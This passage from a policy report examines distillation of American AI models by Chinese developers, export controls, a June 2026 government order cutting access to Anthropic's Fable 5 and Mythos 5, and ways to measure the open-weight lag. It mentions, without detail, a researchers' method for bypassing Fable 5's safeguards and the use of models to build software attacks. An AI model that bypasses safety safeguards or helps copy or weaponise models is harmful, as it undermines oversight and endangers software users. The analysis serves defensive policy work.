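A more modest bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared in October. It would have NIST, the government's standards agency, write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps open models improve.

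### Letting competitors compare evidence

AI companies that share evidence about who is copying their models have to consider two laws. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and the Stored Communications Act limits what a provider may disclose about its customers. In June, CNAS asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for joint guidance on both.

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats should not raise antitrust concerns, and in 2015 Congress wrote a similar exemption into law. Neither clearly covers distillation, because copiers use ordinary accounts and don't need malware or a break-in. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose information to protect its own rights or property, but it is unsettled whether this covers routine sharing across an industry.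 CNAS wants the guidance to cover account details, network addresses and hashed prompts, but not the identities of legitimate users.

Some senators also sought an antitrust exemption for AI in a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Narrow guidance is probably enough to let companies share warnings about copiers, and it gives them less cover for agreeing on prices than an exemption would.

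### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government made its most forceful use of export controls on AI models in a case unrelated to distillation. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, as well as Anthropic's non-citizen employees, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

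Officials had learned of the Amazon researchers' method for getting past Fable 5's safeguards. They feared that hostile users could do the same and gain access to the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the company learned the reason from officials.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. To be sure of excluding every foreigner, it had to cut off all users, so Americans lost access to both models too. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available.

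Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard would stop nearly every new model from any company. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts.

Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, questioned why a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep the British from using American models. Others suspected the restriction was a continuation of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. The security researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic to Anthropic, arguing that it had promoted its models as dangerous and the government had believed it.

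Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with the government and Amazon, and trained the new classifier described earlier. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

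Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, warn them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These promises may be the most lasting result of the order. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order itself protected very little, because other models, including Kimi K2.7, made by Moonshot in China, could find the same software flaws.

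### Nationality as a test for access

A provider usually knows where a customer connects from and which card pays the bill, but neither reveals citizenship, so a French engineer in Boston looks like an American customer. Users' citizenship is even harder to determine for business accounts, because one API key may serve hundreds of employees, or an app with thousands of users whom the provider never deals with.

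Asking customers for passports would take time and money. If 100 million customers submitted one and software could not settle 1% of the cases, staff would have to check a million themselves. At ten minutes each, that would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 90 years of full-time work for one person.

Even a perfect nationality check would turn away a British hospital's security team and admit an American criminal. Copiers would also get through, because resellers can recruit real people to pass identity checks. A ban that covers a developer's own researchers could also spread the know-how it is meant to protect. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China.

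The partial release on 26 June is a better precedent. The government and Anthropic took only two weeks to agree on a group of organisations that could have Mythos 5. Checking each organisation and its intended use is practical for a dangerous model with a few hundred customers. For a product sold to the public, the government would do better to set safeguard requirements and give the provider time to meet them.

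The order is also hard to reconcile with BIS's position, as CNAS described it ten days earlier, that answering API requests does not supply a controlled item. If the Commerce Department can forbid such access by letter, it may already have more power over Chinese developers' API use than the Entity List suggests. Anthropic's account does not explain the order's legal basis, and the order probably ended too soon for a court to test it.

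### Chips and rented computing power

Export controls on chips can limit what a developer does with answers copied from another developer's model, even if nobody detects the copying. CNAS argues that the developer needs computing power to train a better model on those answers, and more to run that model for customers. Copying saves only the computing needed to generate the training examples.

Suppose a developer needs 100 units of computing to build a model, including 20 to generate training examples. Copying those examples from Claude reduces the need to 80. If export controls limit the developer to 60, it still can't build the model as planned and must build a smaller one or take longer.

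However, a shortage of chips also makes copying more attractive. Just Security calls distillation an adaptation to the chip controls, like smuggling chips or renting computers abroad. It cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing at about 74% and China's at 14%. A developer with less computing has good reason to rely partly on work already done on someone else's chips. Controls on chips and on copying therefore need to be used together, since tightening only one pushes developers towards the other route.

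The chip controls have also had gaps. In January the administration relaxed its policy on sales of some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to Chinese commercial buyers. On 31 May BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences for advanced chips wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a company can use chips without importing them by renting them in another firm's data centre.

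A rule announced in mid-November requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and certain other countries to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face additional licensing requirements, because the US government sees a higher risk there that chips will be diverted.

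News reports differ on when the rule takes effect. Tang, writing for the Associated Press, says it took effect immediately, whereas Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives a delay of 90 days. The announcement by BIS (2026) contains no date. It states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

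The rule covers computing power but not a model's answers, so a Chinese developer that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia can still send prompts to Claude through a reseller. According to CNAS, the Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would give BIS explicit authority over both kinds of remote access.

### Objections to punishing copiers

Some people in the industry regard distillation as normal. Elon Musk testified this year, in his lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman, that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. Supporters of sanctions reply that the Chinese campaigns relied on thousands of fraudulent accounts. That is a good argument for sanctioning those campaigns, but the bills also cover foreigners who only break the terms of service. An American company that did the same would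 face a lawsuit at most. This unequal treatment is defensible only if the government can show a threat to security as well as a broken contract.

AI companies also face accusations of hypocrisy, because news organisations, artists and other creators are suing them for training on their work without permission or payment. Just Security argues in reply that American courts can hold those companies responsible if they broke the law, and that the government has its own interest in keeping copied capabilities from China's military, whatever the companies did. This is convincing where a capability has military uses, but much less so where sanctions would mainly protect a company's sales.

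CNAS acknowledges that banned resellers can return under new names. It wants BIS to tell American providers to look closely at any new intermediary that shares servers, staff or payment channels with a listed one, and the Treasury to warn banks about the trade. Payments to American providers may be the resellers' weak point, because resellers usually have to make them with a card or bank account. But the Treasury can't reach the money resellers collect from customers on Chinese shopping sites, and resellers using stolen keys or free credits don't have to pay the provider.

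The most serious risk is retaliation. China's embassy dismissed the White House's April accusations as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. American AI companies have little business in China to lose, but Just Security notes that China has already shown it can restrict exports of critical minerals, and that the United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Just Security advises the US government to tie each penalty to documented conduct, state what would end the penalty, and prepare for shortages beforehand.

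That advice depends on the government carrying out its threats. It has already suspended the rule on subsidiaries for the sake of the trade truce, and it issued the November computing rule on the day Trump left for a trip on which he was due to meet Xi Jinping. A Chinese developer could reasonably bet that negotiators will trade away any penalty before it does much harm.

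## Judging whether the measures slow the spread

A company that bans copiers' accounts, or a government that sanctions copiers, wants to delay their next model or make it weaker. People can test the model the copiers release, but they can't compare it with the one the copiers would have built without interference.

### The experiment nobody can run

The direct test, as CNAS describes it, is to train the same Chinese base model twice under identical conditions, once with the copied data and once without. Outsiders lack the base model, the developer's own training data, and the copied answers, which are scattered across several American companies' systems. The training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars today and, by Epoch AI's projection, over $1 billion by 2027. The result might also soon be out of date, because copiers keep changing what they collect. A developer such as Moonshot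 could run a smaller version on its own models, but it has little reason to publish a result that might get it sanctioned.

The remaining evidence is narrower. Small experiments like those described earlier can isolate the effect of copied answers, but most used student models at least about a hundred times smaller than DeepSeek-R1. Providers' logs record only how much a copier collected.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other records and found that distillation has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a large Qwen model. But leading developers rarely publish how copied data affects their best models.

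CNAS also argues that skilled firms in a highly competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if they copied on this scale without benefit. The argument has some force, but copying is cheap. In the earlier example, as many tokens as R1's fine-tuning set contained cost about $256,000. Paying that much shows only that a company expects the benefit to be worth more.

### How far behind open-weight models are

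The most widely quoted measure of spread is the lag between closed and open-weight models. The usual method is to take an open-weight model's score and find the first closed model that reached it.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another index and found on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks models can complete.

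Two government bodies ran their own tests of Zhipu's GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model matched the six-month-old GPT-5.2 overall and the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, found that it matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, but only matched the nearly seven-month-old Opus 4.5 on simulated networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has few such networks.

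| Source | Date | What the tests measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
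| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The lag depends on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The figure rose to 93 by 3 December only because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. Comparing lags at release is therefore safer. By Raschka's count, the lag at release has not shrunk steadily. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

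None of these figures shows a clear effect from the defences that American companies have added since early 2025. AISI put the lag on hacking at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lag had narrowed by July, and after later testing Kimi K3.1 Pro, AISI judged that it had stayed roughly the same since then. The defences may still have helped, because the lag might have narrowed faster without them.

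### Why a gap in scores can mislead

CAISI's results show how much depends on the choice of test. The table compares GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
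| ExploitBench (building attacks on software flaws) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

The two models look equal on mathematics because both get nearly every question right and the tests have no harder ones to separate them. PortBench is the only test in the table that CAISI keeps private, so developers can't have trained on it, and Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high on it as the other model. Secrecy explains only part of that gap, since the relative gap is even wider on ExploitBench, which is public. The models also differ more on these two tests because both tests are hard.

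One would expect a pattern like this if Chinese developers had copied answers to familiar kinds of problems. CNAS points out that one would also expect it if they had spent their limited resources on commercially useful skills, and that outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

Combining tests into an index helps, but the answer depends on the index. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. When Dborin repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the lag was 93 days.

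Indexes also become outdated. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging all models by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to an era. Eventually all the good models pass an old test, and the lag on it falls to zero whether or not the followers have caught up on current work.

The uncertainty in an index can be as large as the gap. Epoch AI put the average gap at 8 points, but its ranges for two models released three days apart each span 11 points. The range is 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6, released in April, and 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5, the later of the two.

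A single overall figure for the lag can also hide a serious weakness. Kimi K3 was about three months behind overall when its weights came out, but in the joint British and American hacking test mentioned earlier, it scored 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

These comparisons usually leave out models that a company has finished but not released. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a rival matches it in July. The public lag is three months, but the rival took six months to catch up. If the developer had held the model back until June, the public lag would have been one month. Delaying releases to protect a lead can therefore make the lead look smaller.

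Price also matters. AISI estimated that one attempt at a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $85 would pay for about 71 attempts with the DeepSeek model. Repeated attempts won't help with a step the model can't do at all, but they may help with one it manages occasionally.

### How much distillation contributes

The NSA, CISA and FBI take the strongest position. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement", and they say distillation significantly shortens development and reduces its cost. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed.

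Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner told the Senate committee that several other factors, some legitimate and some not, were "at least as important". *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) goes further, arguing that copied data is an efficient way to start training a model to reason but far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that losing it would not greatly hamper these companies.

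Part of the dispute is over what Chinese developers would do if they couldn't distill American models. CNAS notes that China's industry for expert-written training data and practice environments is relatively small, and infers that Chinese developers may rely on American models for these. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* replies that such an industry is easy to enter and would grow to meet demand. It predicts that a complete cut-off would set Chinese developers back temporarily, hurting independent companies such as Moonshot most and large technology firms with their own data less.

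That prediction is testable. If a crackdown is effective, the independents should fall further behind Alibaba and ByteDance. One reason to doubt the prediction is that Alibaba ran the largest campaign Anthropic has disclosed, which is surprising if the company hardly needs the data.

The argument from computing power is harder to settle. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect developers with few chips to discover new methods faster than those with many, and notes that OpenAI and Google produced many of the most important innovations. If so, developers with few chips are probably keeping up partly by imitation. But they can copy published methods, or work out how a product was made, without training on its answers.

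Raschka's figures also include Amazon, another developer that is catching up. Its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, nearly twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Copying could explain part of the difference, as could Moonshot's greater experience with open-weight models.

In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman say the size of the effect is unclear. They add that copying may lead Americans to overestimate China, much as Americans overestimated Soviet missiles during the Cold War. A model can score nearly as well as the leading models while its developer still depends on them for the next improvement.

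### Checking the advisory's dates

The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but some of these came out after that period. Comparing the list with DeepSeek's own releases raises a larger problem.

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates the release of DeepSeek's V3 to December 2024 and R1 to January 2025. Of the models in question, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and perhaps a small version of one of them, were available by then. Epoch AI dates Claude 3.7 to February 2025, Grok 4 to July, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 to August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to September. These later models cannot have contributed to the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have supplied ordinary training examples, but they were not reasoning models, and reasoning was R1's main advance.

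The agencies may instead have meant the whole R1 and V3 families. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.2 that December. Claude 3.7 could have helped with the R1 update, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 with V3.2. In that case, the copying must have continued well past mid-2025, so the stated period is still wrong.

The evidence that copying took place comes mainly from the providers' own logs, so mistakes like these don't undermine it. They are a further reason to doubt the word "core", because without a published measurement readers have to trust the agencies to get the details right. Toner's view fits the public evidence better.

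### When a rival's model comes out late

A shortage of chips delays models, and the November rule on rented computing power may make that shortage worse. A late Chinese release would therefore not by itself show that defences against distillation work.

If Moonshot or Zhipu releases its next model late, analysts should ask what the company ran short of. A company that can no longer copy answers from a competitor's model might hire more experts to write training data, copy from a different model, or release a model that is weaker in the skills it used to copy. A company short of chips is more likely to raise prices, limit customers' use or train a smaller model. Without such signs, the company's own explanation is weak evidence, since blaming export controls is easier than admitting to having copied a competitor. If the signs point to a chip shortage, the delay is not evidence that account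 bans or altered outputs are working.

### A scorecard

No single sign is enough, but several that agree would be persuasive.

| What to watch | The measure is working | The problem has only moved |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious traffic | Falls at all the large providers | Falls at one provider but rises at another, or on older models |
| Resellers' prices | Rise for every leading American model | Rise for one company's models only |
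| Choice of teacher | Developers pay for more original data | Developers copy an open-weight model instead |
| Lag on private tests | Widens over several releases | Widens in one protected skill only |
| Trial copying by the provider's own staff | The student gains little, even after reinforcement learning | The student gains little from one model but a lot from another |

Developers may already be switching teachers. Lambert expects them to use open-weight teachers more, since these are now strong and may be easier to distil from, so developers no longer need Claude or GPT. If they do switch, a provider would see its suspicious traffic fall and might attribute the drop to its new identity checks. Switching would still slow copiers a little if the open-weight teacher were three months behind the best closed one.

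Nobody can run an experiment that compares how capabilities spread with and without a defence. The closest a provider can get is trial copying, in which its staff could train three copies of the same open-weight model with equal computing. The first would learn only from ordinary data, the second would also learn from the provider's answers with the defence off, and the third would learn from ordinary data and answers with the defence on.

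Share of the gain removed = (second score − third score) ÷ (second score − first score)

If the scores were 50%, 62% and 59%, the defence would have removed 3 of the 12 points gained, or a quarter. The staff should be free to clean the data and ask again, as real copiers do. The result would apply to a mid-sized model rather than to Kimi, but the test would measure the defence's effect directly, and an auditor could repeat it.

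### Comparing months of delay with the cost to honest users

Because nobody knows how many months a measure adds, it is easier to ask how many it would need to add to be worth its cost:

Break-even delay = yearly cost to honest users ÷ value of one month's delay

The provider from the earlier example has 9,990,000 honest accounts. Its classifier wrongly flags 99,900 of them, and the provider asks their owners to prove their identity. If that takes each owner ten minutes, and the 5,000 or so who fail each lose 20 hours of work, honest customers lose about 117,000 hours in total. If the provider also hides its model's reasoning from everyone, and each honest customer loses one minute a week as a result, that adds about 8.7 million hours over a year.

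If the provider decides that a month's delay is worth a million hours of its customers' time, the identity checks are worthwhile if they slow copiers by about three and a half days. Hiding the reasoning would have to slow them by nearly nine months, which would almost quadruple the lag that Raschka measured. Even with only a rough estimate of the effect, the provider can see that the identity checks are likely to be worthwhile and that hiding the reasoning probably isn't. The figures are invented, but a provider could replace most of them with its own records.

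The value of a month's delay depends on the goal. For a company protecting its sales, it is roughly the extra profit from staying ahead that month, while for a dangerous capability it depends on what defenders do with the time. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 in October to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at about $1,000 each. Delaying such a model by another month would have helped most if Firefox's developers had used the time to speed up delivery of their fixes.

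A total of hours lost also doesn't show who loses them. Losing a minute a week is a nuisance for a student, but a hospital that loses access for 20 hours during a cyberattack could suffer serious harm. Before comparing totals, a provider should set a limit on the harm to any one customer. It should drop or redesign any measure that exceeds that limit, however many months the measure might delay the spread.
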